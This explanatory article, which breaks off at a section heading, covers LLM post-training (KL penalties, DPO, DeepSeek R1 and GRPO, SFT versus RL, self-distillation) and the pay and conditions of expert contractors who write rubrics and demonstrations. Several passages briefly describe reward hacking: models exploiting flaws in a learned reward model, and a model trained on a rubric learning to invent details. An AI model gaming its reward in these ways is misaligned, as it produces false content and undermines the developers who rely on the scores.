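Here $p_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives the token, $p_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ was 0.02. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the ratio is 3, its logarithm is about 1.1, and the penalty for that token is 0.022 points of reward. A token that has become less likely adds slightly to the reward. But averaged over the model's own answers, the log ratio is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative, so the penalty lowers the average reward whenever the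 model moves away from the SFT model.

The penalty adds up over the tokens in an answer. If 100 tokens had each become three times as likely, it would be 2.2 points. A lead of 2.2 points on the reward model's scale corresponds to a 90% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, so only a clear improvement would justify such a large change.

OpenAI measured its models by how often annotators preferred their answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which it chose as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the range. This comparison showed how much the later training had added. OpenAI also shifted the reward scale so that the annotators' demonstrations scored zero on average.

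Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Meta used for Llama 3, needs a reference model too, and this is normally the SFT model. For a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Training starts from the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, making the better answer ten times as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely reduces the loss to 0.49. DPO has no separate penalty, because the loss already measures every change from the reference model.

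### R1-Zero, trained without demonstrations

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe two models built on DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion parameters. They skipped SFT for the first, R1-Zero, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. Each question went through four steps:

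1. A template told the model to reason first and then answer, in two marked-off parts.
2. The model wrote 16 answers.
3. Software checked whether each final answer was correct, or whether a program passed its tests. It also checked that the answer had the required format.
4. Training made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The last step used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its weight in training is

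$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0, each correct answer has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Guo and colleagues avoided a learned reward model for these problems because models had learned to exploit its flaws during large-scale training.

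Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in all. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent in the model's reasoning during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged only after about 8,000 steps. Nobody had shown the model a solution that stopped to reconsider, but answers that did so were presumably correct more often.

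R1-Zero had no SFT model to use as the reference for a KL penalty. DeepSeek kept the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, but measured it from a reference model that it replaced with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The team wanted room to explore over thousands of steps, and updating the reference let the model move far from its starting point while still limiting how fast it changed. The team also noted that a penalty that adds up over tokens, as InstructGPT's did, may discourage long answers, which R1-Zero needed for hard problems.

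The base model had probably seen similar reasoning before. Its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and the team found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages. As a check, the team applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the official instruction-tuned version. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not depend on copied reasoning, although the score was much lower than with DeepSeek's own base model, which shows how much the base model matters. The team saw no meaningful improvement on AIME in other early experiments with 7-billion-parameter and 16-billion-parameter models.

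R1-Zero was also a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, wrote text that was hard to read, and followed its reasoning with a final answer but no explanation. The rewards had covered only reasoning problems, and the model did badly at writing and general questions.

### How DeepSeek made R1's starting demonstrations

For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base model on a few thousand demonstrations before any reinforcement learning. It called these "cold-start" data. People did not write the solutions from scratch:

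1. The team collected thousands of reasoning prompts, and R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each.
2. Software kept solutions that had the correct final answer and a readable format. It removed those that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
3. Annotators rewrote examples of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
4. A language model used the edited examples as a guide for rewriting more. DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant, translated reasoning into the language of the question and added a clear written solution. Its instructions forbade adding reasoning steps that were not in the original.
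5. Annotators checked the rewritten examples.

People therefore changed the style of the reasoning that R1-Zero had produced. The supplement describes the motive as mainly "product-driven", because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 uses "I" more often. DeepSeek concedes that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and attributes its vividness to DeepSeek's own design choices rather than to human-like intelligence.

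After this first SFT stage, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, adding a reward for the share of words in the right language. It then used rejection sampling to build a much larger SFT set of about 800,000 examples. For reasoning problems, the team kept only correct solutions, about 600,000 of them. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and reused some of DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. Annotators checked the outputs for which DeepSeek-V3 had generated reasoning. The 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens and total about 4.3 billion, nearly 7,000 times as much text as InstructGPT's annotators wrote.

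The team fine-tuned the base model again on this larger set and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows R1's results across these stages. The AlpacaEval figures are the percentage of comparisons in which R1's answers beat another model's, and the other figures are percentages of tasks done correctly.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after starting demonstrations | After first RL | After 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
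|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Editing code (Aider-Polyglot) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
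| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After training on the starting demonstrations, R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small dataset. Still, SFT on only a few thousand examples raised the base model's score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero had needed 5.3 million attempts to achieve. The examples could do this because they contained methods that R1-Zero had already found. As with s1 and LIMO, a small set of worked solutions improved performance a lot, but most of the cost was in producing the model that wrote them.

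The last stage brought the largest gain on open-ended requests. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could raise the reward while performance on programming problems fell.

R1-Zero still did better than the final R1 on graduate-level science and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it scored 88.1% against R1's 78.8%. These results are consistent with human-friendly reasoning reducing the model's ability, but R1 also went through different training stages on different data, so the lower scores may have other causes.

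DeepSeek puts the computing cost at $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the SFT data and $82,000 for R1, assuming $2 per processor-hour. These figures leave out the annotators' pay and the much larger cost of pretraining.

### Copying R1 into smaller models

The same project also produced strong evidence for SFT. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and another with SFT on the 800,000 examples.

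| Test | Reinforcement learning | SFT on R1's data |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The copy trained with SFT did better on every test, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. However, it could imitate a model about twenty times its size, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning had to find its own methods. The comparison shows that SFT works very well when good answers already exist. It provides little evidence about demonstrations written by people, who would have struggled to produce hundreds of thousands of solutions averaging several thousand tokens.

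DeepSeek concluded that it needed both demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can discover ways of reasoning that annotators do not write down, because people tend to leave out the steps where they check or abandon an idea. For creative writing and open-ended questions, where a reliable score is hard to define, the company still used human annotation to create training answers and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

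### Memorization and new rules

DeepSeek changed several things at once because it was trying to build a good model. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran a narrower test in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B under one set of rules, then tested it under a different set, which the prompt explained.

In their card game, the model must use each of four cards once to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For a king, a 5, a 4 and an ace, which counts as 1, a solution under the training rule is (10 − 4) × (5 − 1). This fails under the test rule because the king is now 13, but (13 − 5) × (4 − 1) works.

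The second task was to navigate city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". Each task had a text-only version and one with images. The table gives success rates under the new rules for the card task and the accuracy of individual steps for navigation. The starting model had already received some SFT.

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After further SFT |
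|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning always improved performance under the unfamiliar rules, and SFT always reduced it. The gains in the card game were small, and even the better model failed about 85% of the time. In navigation, SFT reduced performance from 80.8% to as little as 1.3%, probably because the model kept answering "north" when only words like "left" were permitted, not because it had forgotten how to navigate.

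*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this reading. If every training prompt describes the same rule, a model can score perfectly without using the description. When the prompts varied during training, models trained by SFT handled new instructions well and did no worse on the original task. Demonstrations that included the reasoning also helped models solve harder problems than those in training, such as card games with five cards and larger grids in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines.

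This does not make Chu's results wrong, because many real SFT datasets do contain fixed templates and answers without reasoning, such as FLAN's "Yes" and "No" answers. But the results only show what SFT does with narrow data, so the paper's title is too broad. Chu and colleagues themselves found SFT useful before reinforcement learning, because it stabilized the format of the model's answers.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

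Developers also want a model to keep its old skills when it learns a new one. InstructGPT lost some reading ability during SFT and more during reinforcement learning. In later experiments, reinforcement learning caused smaller losses than SFT.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each task, they used the same prompts for training on demonstrations and for reinforcement learning. The reward for reinforcement learning marked only success or failure, and there was no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six tests of existing abilities, including general knowledge and programming.

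As the new skill improved, scores on the old tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with SFT. The difference was largest for mathematics, where even small gains on the new task with SFT came with a sharp loss on the old ones. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that this happens because a task often has many correct answers, and reinforcement learning favours those the model already tends to give. They tested this with a small network that only had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit.

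Suppose the network sees a 4 and initially gives "4" a probability of 0.7, "0" a probability of 0.01, and all the even digits together 0.9. Reinforcement learning can make it always right by removing the odd digits and scaling up the rest. The KL divergence of this new model from the original is $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11. An annotator who happened to label every even digit "0" would also be correct, but a network that learned this would have a divergence of $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6. (These probabilities are invented.)

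In the digit experiment, the KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. In the language models, it explained 71%. The researchers then calculated the set of correct labels that required the least change. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

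This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the loss function. It also suggests a drawback of human writing, since an annotator picks one of many correct answers without knowing which is closest to the model's own. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* also found better results from familiar wording, which fits this account. However, the language model was small and had already been instruction-tuned. A base model has to change its behaviour considerably to become an assistant, so staying close to the base model cannot be the only goal.

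Lai and colleagues argued that models trained with reinforcement learning forget less because they also learn from wrong answers, which are absent from SFT data. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by comparing methods that differed in whether they trained on the model's own answers and whether they penalized wrong ones. Training a model only on its own correct answers also preserved old skills, so the reduced forgetting seems to come from using on-policy data.

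### Rewarding similarity to a demonstration

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and for most of what people ask an assistant there is no correct answer to check. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, used the demonstration itself to provide one. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers. A separate model converts each answer, and the demonstration, into a list of numbers called an embedding, which represents the meaning of a text. The reward for an answer $y$ with demonstration $y^*$ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

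$$r(x,y,y^*) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}.$$

Unlike the SFT loss, this reward can score "It is Paris." nearly as high as "Paris." A weakness is that two answers giving different dates for the same event probably have very similar embeddings, even though one is false.

The researchers, who work at the AI company Inflection, trained three base models on 100,000 examples from each of two instruction collections. With one of the collections, Qwen-7B won 21.01% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after SFT, 26.34% after RLSR and 30.73% after SFT followed by RLSR. RLSR also beat SFT on most of 18 standard tests in five of the six combinations of model and data, and on half of them in the sixth.

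Scores for Llama-8B on the Tülu collection show where these wins came from.

| Test | Base model | SFT | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4 | 57.0 | 65.0 |
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 33.0 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 49.8 | 58.6 | 59.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.2 | 44.5 | 40.2 |

RLSR scored higher than SFT on the knowledge tests because it left the base model's score almost unchanged, while SFT lowered it. On programming, SFT improved the model more. The drop in knowledge scores fits the work on forgetting, but the SFT runs may also have been poorly tuned. Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for the Llama and Qwen models in RLSR, but used a single rate for every SFT run. A lower rate might have avoided some of the losses. RLSR also used considerably more computation, because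 it generated and scored eight answers to every prompt. The paper describes the reference answers as human-labelled, but the Tülu collections contain much model-written text.

### What makes an SFT baseline fair

Comparisons like these can easily favour one side. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that earlier studies differed in whether the demonstrations included long reasoning and in how many times the model went through them. For example, Chu's team used demonstrations without long reasoning, and another group trained for relatively few passes through the data. Many studies also started from instruction-tuned models and measured how well they kept old abilities, which is different from measuring how well they acquire new ones.

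The number of passes over the demonstrations also affects the comparison. Stopping InstructGPT's SFT training at the lowest held-out loss would have produced a weaker baseline, but too many passes, or too high a learning rate, can damage skills the model already had. A fair study therefore tries several settings for both methods, as *RL's Razor* did.

Equal data is harder to define, because an SFT dataset often has one answer per prompt while reinforcement learning generates many. R1-Zero, for example, generated 16 each time it saw a question. Giving both methods the same prompts can leave SFT with far fewer answers. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, using Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. SFT generalized much better when it had as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning, and it generalized as well as reinforcement learning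 when the researchers matched the total number of attempts instead. A carefully mixed dataset also worked much better than one generated entirely by a larger model. With both the mixed dataset and the larger number of examples from matching total attempts, SFT outperformed reinforcement learning.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, also looks for an explanation in the data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap.

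The table lists what each of the main comparisons kept equal.

| Comparison | Equal for both methods | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Starting model and training rule | SFT answers lacked long reasoning; reinforcement learning received feedback on each attempt |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Prompts, model and a wide search over settings | Source of the answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Prompts, reference answers and base model | Computation, training software and tuning of the learning rate |
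| DeepSeek, on Qwen2.5-32B | Base model | SFT learned from a much larger model |
| Hou and colleagues | Total number of attempts | SFT's best result also used a mixture of sources |

Hou's result is the best evidence that SFT as a technique can generalize. It is much less encouraging for human-written demonstrations, because no team of annotators could write as many answers as reinforcement learning generates. Matching that number of answers also removes much of SFT's cost advantage. SFT remains cheap when the answers already exist, and is still simpler when nobody can define a score.

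### Learning on-policy from a demonstration

If training on the model's own answers is what protects old skills, a developer might want to use demonstrations without making the model copy their text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which one model acts as both student and teacher:

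1. The student sees only the prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, which is the same model with the demonstration added to its prompt, reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the demonstration answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris." and the student begins, "It is". SFT would never train on this opening. In SDFT, the teacher has the demonstration in its prompt and gives "Paris" a high probability as the next word, so the student learns the answer in its own phrasing. The method resembles Anthropic's context distillation, except that each prompt has its own demonstration and the student trains on text it generates itself. It is also close to DAgger, with the prompted model replacing the human expert.

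In experiments, models trained with SDFT learned new skills and facts more accurately than models trained with SFT, and forgot much less. A single model could also learn several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) helps isolate the benefit of on-policy data. Its method, SDPO, also trains a model on its own answers with guidance from a copy that has extra information in its prompt. As a baseline, the researchers had the original copy write answers and used the successful ones for SFT. This baseline learned significantly less than SDPO on programming problems and forgot more on tests of instruction following, open-ended requests and general knowledge. Since a version of the same model supplied the guidance in both cases, a stronger teacher cannot explain the difference.

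That result seems to conflict with the digit experiment, in which SFT on fixed answers from a trained network did as well as reinforcement learning. The results differ possibly because those answers came from a network that had finished training and stayed close to the original, whereas the SDPO baseline learned from a copy whose extra information may have led it to write answers the student would not have reached.

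An older way to limit forgetting is to mix in earlier training data, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that developers may no longer have that data, which is one reason for the interest in self-distillation.

In self-distillation, the teacher is only as good as the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, so a weak model may gain little from a difficult demonstration. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) adds that, because the student trains on its own attempts, the variety of answers it can already produce affects what it learns. The paper also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen common solutions while suppressing rare but useful ones. A human-written demonstration can contain such a rare solution, but researchers do not yet have a full theory of how much of it the student learns when only the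 teacher sees the demonstration.

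## Paid experts in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek could train R1-Zero on scores alone because software can check a mathematical answer or run a program. Software can't check a legal memo or a care plan this way, so AI developers pay lawyers, doctors, bankers and other professionals to write down what a good answer must contain. The same person often writes an ideal answer as part of the same paid task.

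Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as intermediaries that recruit skilled professionals for AI laboratories, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. According to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, vendors such as Scale hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling early in the AI boom. Mercor began in 2023 as a largely automated staffing agency. OpenAI had used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, but according to *Feeding the machine*, Scale approached Mercor in early 2024 because it needed 1,200 software engineers.

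### A project that lasted a few days

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge. One of them, whom he calls Katya, had struggled as a freelance journalist. She then went to graduate school and turned to content marketing, but found that AI had taken over much of the work. An AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her on camera, and a few weeks later Mercor offered her a job. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software.

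Mercor added her to a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working. Each task had four steps:

1. The worker wrote a prompt that someone might give a chatbot.
2. The same worker wrote the chatbot's ideal response.
3. The worker then wrote a rubric, a detailed checklist of the criteria that defined that response.
4. Other workers reviewed the result.

One task took several hours. Managers called the customer "the client" and never told Katya whose model she was helping to train. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Two days after she started, the project stopped abruptly, and a few days after that a supervisor told everyone it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on an apartment.

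People across the industry gave Dzieza a similar explanation for such stoppages. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, say, and orders a batch of examples from a vendor. Work pauses while the developer trains the model on the batch and checks the effect. The developer may then want more of the same, a different kind of example, or work from organic chemists only, or it may have enough. The interruptions are partly the result of testing each batch before ordering more, which is a sensible way to develop a dataset, but most of the burden falls on the contractors.

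Katya later joined a nearly identical project that paid $8 an hour less. The prompt now also had to make the model fail, but she got no extra time for this.

### What the experts write

Katya's first task combined a demonstration with a rubric. Other projects require only one of these, or neither. The examples in the table come from Dzieza's interviews, a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished, and *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* from the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

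| What the developer gets | Example | A demonstration? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal answer | An entire science-fiction screenplay | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | Every step towards an ideal answer, written as if a chatbot were thinking | Yes |
| Rubric | A checklist for one prompt | No |
| Hard problem | A clinical case that the model gets wrong | Only if the expert also writes the right answer |
| Judgement of model output | A critique of a news article written by AI | No |
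| Simulated workplace | A hundred or more documents from an invented mining company | No |
| Recording or description | A caption of everything that happens in a video clip | Yes, for a model that describes videos |

Confidentiality agreements prevent contractors from describing their projects in detail, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the spending goes to each kind of work. The workers who have talked to reporters mostly describe rubrics, hard problems and reviewing. Contractors still write answers, but these seem to have become one part of a larger order.

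One project for social workers leaves the writing of answers to the model. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes the work of Tasha Kozak, who works in the public schools of Tampa, Florida, and for Mercor in her spare time. Her team of 40 writes instructions based on fictional cases. One asks a model to draft the developmental history of a pupil who needs a special education plan, using interviews, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third supplies further information for training.

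Developers can also buy work that already exists. Mercor advertised for start-up chief technology officers or co-founders who could authorize access to a large codebase in everyday use, and told TechCrunch that a few had accepted. LIMA had also used existing work, taking most of its answers from websites for free.

### How a rubric becomes a score

Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing a rubric to designing the bar exam. In the simplest version, each criterion $k$ carries $w_k$ points, and $c_k(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets it and 0 if not. The score is the share of points the answer earns:

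$$r(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

An invented rubric for the pupil's history might look like this.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the mother's account of when the child began to speak | 2 |
| Points out that the mother and the school records disagree about absences | 4 |
| Offers no medical diagnosis of its own | 3 |
| Uses words a parent would understand | 1 |

A draft that misses the disagreement but meets the other three criteria scores 0.6. Two drafts that meet all four both score 1, even if they share almost no sentences, whereas SFT would train the model towards whichever one the annotator wrote.

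The score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a person or, far more cheaply, a language model checking the criteria. This also helps explain why vendors ask for prompts that the model fails. DeepSeek's method needs attempts at the same prompt to earn different rewards. A prompt the model always handles perfectly is therefore useless, and so is one it always fails if the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. With a rubric, several flawed attempts can still earn different scores, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, so the model can learn from the prompt.

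A rubric can only reward what its writer thought to include. A draft that invented a criminal record for the father could meet all four criteria above, and a model trained against them for long enough might learn to add invented details to its histories. Buying an ideal answer along with the rubric probably guards against some of this. If the expert's own answer fails a criterion, or a reviewer sees that it is good for reasons the rubric omits, the rubric needs more work. The developer can also use the answer for SFT before reinforcement learning starts.

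Vendors pay professionals to write reasoning traces, which spell out every step, to recover some of what ordinary demonstrations omit. People usually leave out the steps where they check or abandon an idea, which was one reason DeepSeek let R1-Zero develop its own way of reasoning. An expert who reconstructs those steps afterwards, in a chatbot's voice, may still make the reasoning look tidier than it was.

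### Who states the pay figures

The best-known averages for expert pay come from Mercor, which recruits the experts. Its page for experts lists $111 an hour, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that the average is about $125. The usual comparison is $31 an hour for AI trainers in general. Mercor, which gains from a wide gap between expert and general pay, also compiled that figure, using the job sites Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed.

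Some advertised rates are much higher. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* relays a Bloomberg report that Surge offered up to $1,000 for the expertise of start-up chief executives and venture capital partners.

| Work | Dollars per hour | Who states it |
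|---|---|---|
| Mercor experts, average | 111 | Mercor's website, in Dagens PS |
| Mercor experts, average | About 125 | Foody, in Dagens PS |
| AI trainers in general, average | 31 | Mercor, from job sites, in Dagens PS |
| Doctors at Mercor | 110 to 250 | Mercor's adverts, in Dagens PS |
| Lawyers at Mercor | 60 to 150 | Mercor's adverts, in Dagens PS |
| Poets at Mercor | Up to 150 | The Wall Street Journal, in Mint |
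| Civil rights attorneys | 400 | Recruiters' adverts, in PYMNTS |
| Chief executives and investors at Surge | Up to 1,000 | Bloomberg, in Slashdot |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Mercor | 21, later 16 | Dzieza |

Some workers get far less than the advertised rates. Luca Sessini, an Italian lawyer, told Fast Company that his legal assignments start at around $80. In April 2026, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported on a company that promised €26 an hour or more for labelling data in Swedish. Workers on LinkedIn described pay closer to €3.

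The Wall Street Journal reported that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors during 2025. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a republished New York Times article, gives 30,000 as the number of contractors Mercor pays, and puts their total pay at more than $4 million a day. Bloomberg put the daily total at over $1.5 million in November 2025.

The newer figures work out to about $133 per contractor per day, or 72 minutes of work at $111 an hour. Either most of Mercor's contractors work very little, or a typical one earns much less than the advertised average. Both are probably true, since Kozak works 20 hours a week and about 5,000 people joined the Instagram project at $21 an hour.

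The market has grown quickly. Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of about $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million or $1 billion four months earlier, depending on the report. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that Handshake, once a job site for graduates, now earns revenue from AI training at an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

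Foody says that laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. This is hard to reconcile with workers waiting at their screens for tasks. The shortage may be limited to particular specialists at particular times, leaving other workers waiting.

### The cost of an accepted example

The cost of an example depends on how long people spend on it and how often it survives review. Let $h_w$ and $h_r$ be the hours of writing and reviewing, $w$ the hourly wage and $a$ the share of examples accepted. Then

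$$\text{cost per accepted example} = \frac{(h_w + h_r)\,w}{a}.$$

The wages below are Mercor's averages. The hours and the 80% acceptance rate are assumptions, and the reviewer earns the same as the writer.

| | Expert example | Simple example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and review | 2.5 hours | 0.35 hours |
| Wage | $111 | $31 |
| Accepted | 80% | 80% |
| Cost per accepted example | $347 | $14 |
| Cost of 10,000 accepted examples | $3.47 million | $136,000 |

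The expert example costs about 26 times as much because the expert's wage is 3.6 times as high and the task takes seven times as long. If an expert example took eight hours in all, it would cost $1,110.

These figures cover only wages, and clients also pay the vendor's margin. At $4 million a day, Mercor would pay its contractors about $1.46 billion a year out of gross revenue of $2 billion, so clients pay roughly $1.37 for each dollar of wages. At that ratio, the 10,000 expert examples would cost about $4.75 million. This estimate is rough because the pay and revenue figures come from different months and Mercor supplied both.

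For comparison, Alpaca's model-written examples cost less than one cent each. DeepSeek valued the computing for R1's post-training, including R1-Zero, at $294,000, which would pay for about 850 expert examples before the vendor's margin. The biggest laboratories spend much more on reinforcement learning. Still, at these prices, a developer that ordered tens of thousands of expert examples could easily spend more on them than on the computing to train with them.

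A developer can spread the cost of a rubric over many answers. If a rubric takes 2.5 hours of expert time and the developer uses it to score 1,000 of the model's attempts, the expert time costs about 35 cents per scored answer, not counting the computing needed to generate and grade the attempts. An ideal answer used for SFT provides only one target, however many times the model trains on it.

The cost of a usable example depends most on the acceptance rate when experts must write prompts that the model fails to answer correctly. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025, the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he chose, and he was lucky to submit one. Each usable example therefore cost three or four times as much for the same hours. According to Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for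 Surge, also writes problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, then gets the answer from the latest ChatGPT half an hour later.

### Tests, reviewers and time trackers

Vendors assure customers that a qualified person did the work, so they check people as well as their examples. Mercor first has an AI conduct a structured video interview, which lasts 20 minutes according to Contrary Research, an investor's research site. The company asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screens. It claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, the Turkish news site Bianet reported in October 2026.

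That acceptance rate is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because it also depends on how many people apply. Interviewing one more applicant with AI costs almost nothing, and Mercor attracts more applicants by paying existing contractors $250 for a successful referral. Someone can also talk well about a case in an interview and still write a poor rubric. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT at least included a writing test.

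Once hired, some workers write rubrics, others grade those rubrics, and others use them to grade a chatbot's answers. Mercor requires time-tracking software. A film worker whom Dzieza calls Chris said the software recorded his activity to the second, prompted him to confirm he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes, and could label time as unproductive, which might reduce his pay.

Vendors say they need this software to count hours and enforce their bans on AI use. A Mercor spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI. Studies of crowdworkers in 2023 had already found widespread use of language models.

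Tight deadlines can undermine the same checks. One retail expert had to stump a model by asking it for inventory dashboards. Mercor cut the target time per task from eight hours to five, and later to three and a half. She switched off the tracker and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to phrase a prompt they could not answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human. A good part of this expert work therefore came from the kind of system it was meant to correct.

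Chris broke the rules in the opposite direction, by recording fewer hours than he worked. He turned the tracker off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid if he went over the target. A manager who looked at the logs would conclude that the shorter target was realistic. The missing hours would also make the cost estimates above look more accurate than they are.

Workers also had trouble getting guidance. Chris complained that workers who asked for help on Slack might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the advice to use their judgement. On a project Bianet describes, some team leaders told workers not to message or tag them, although the rubrics kept changing. Replacing workers often makes this worse, since each new group has to learn the rules again.

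### Cancelled work, lawsuits and contented contractors

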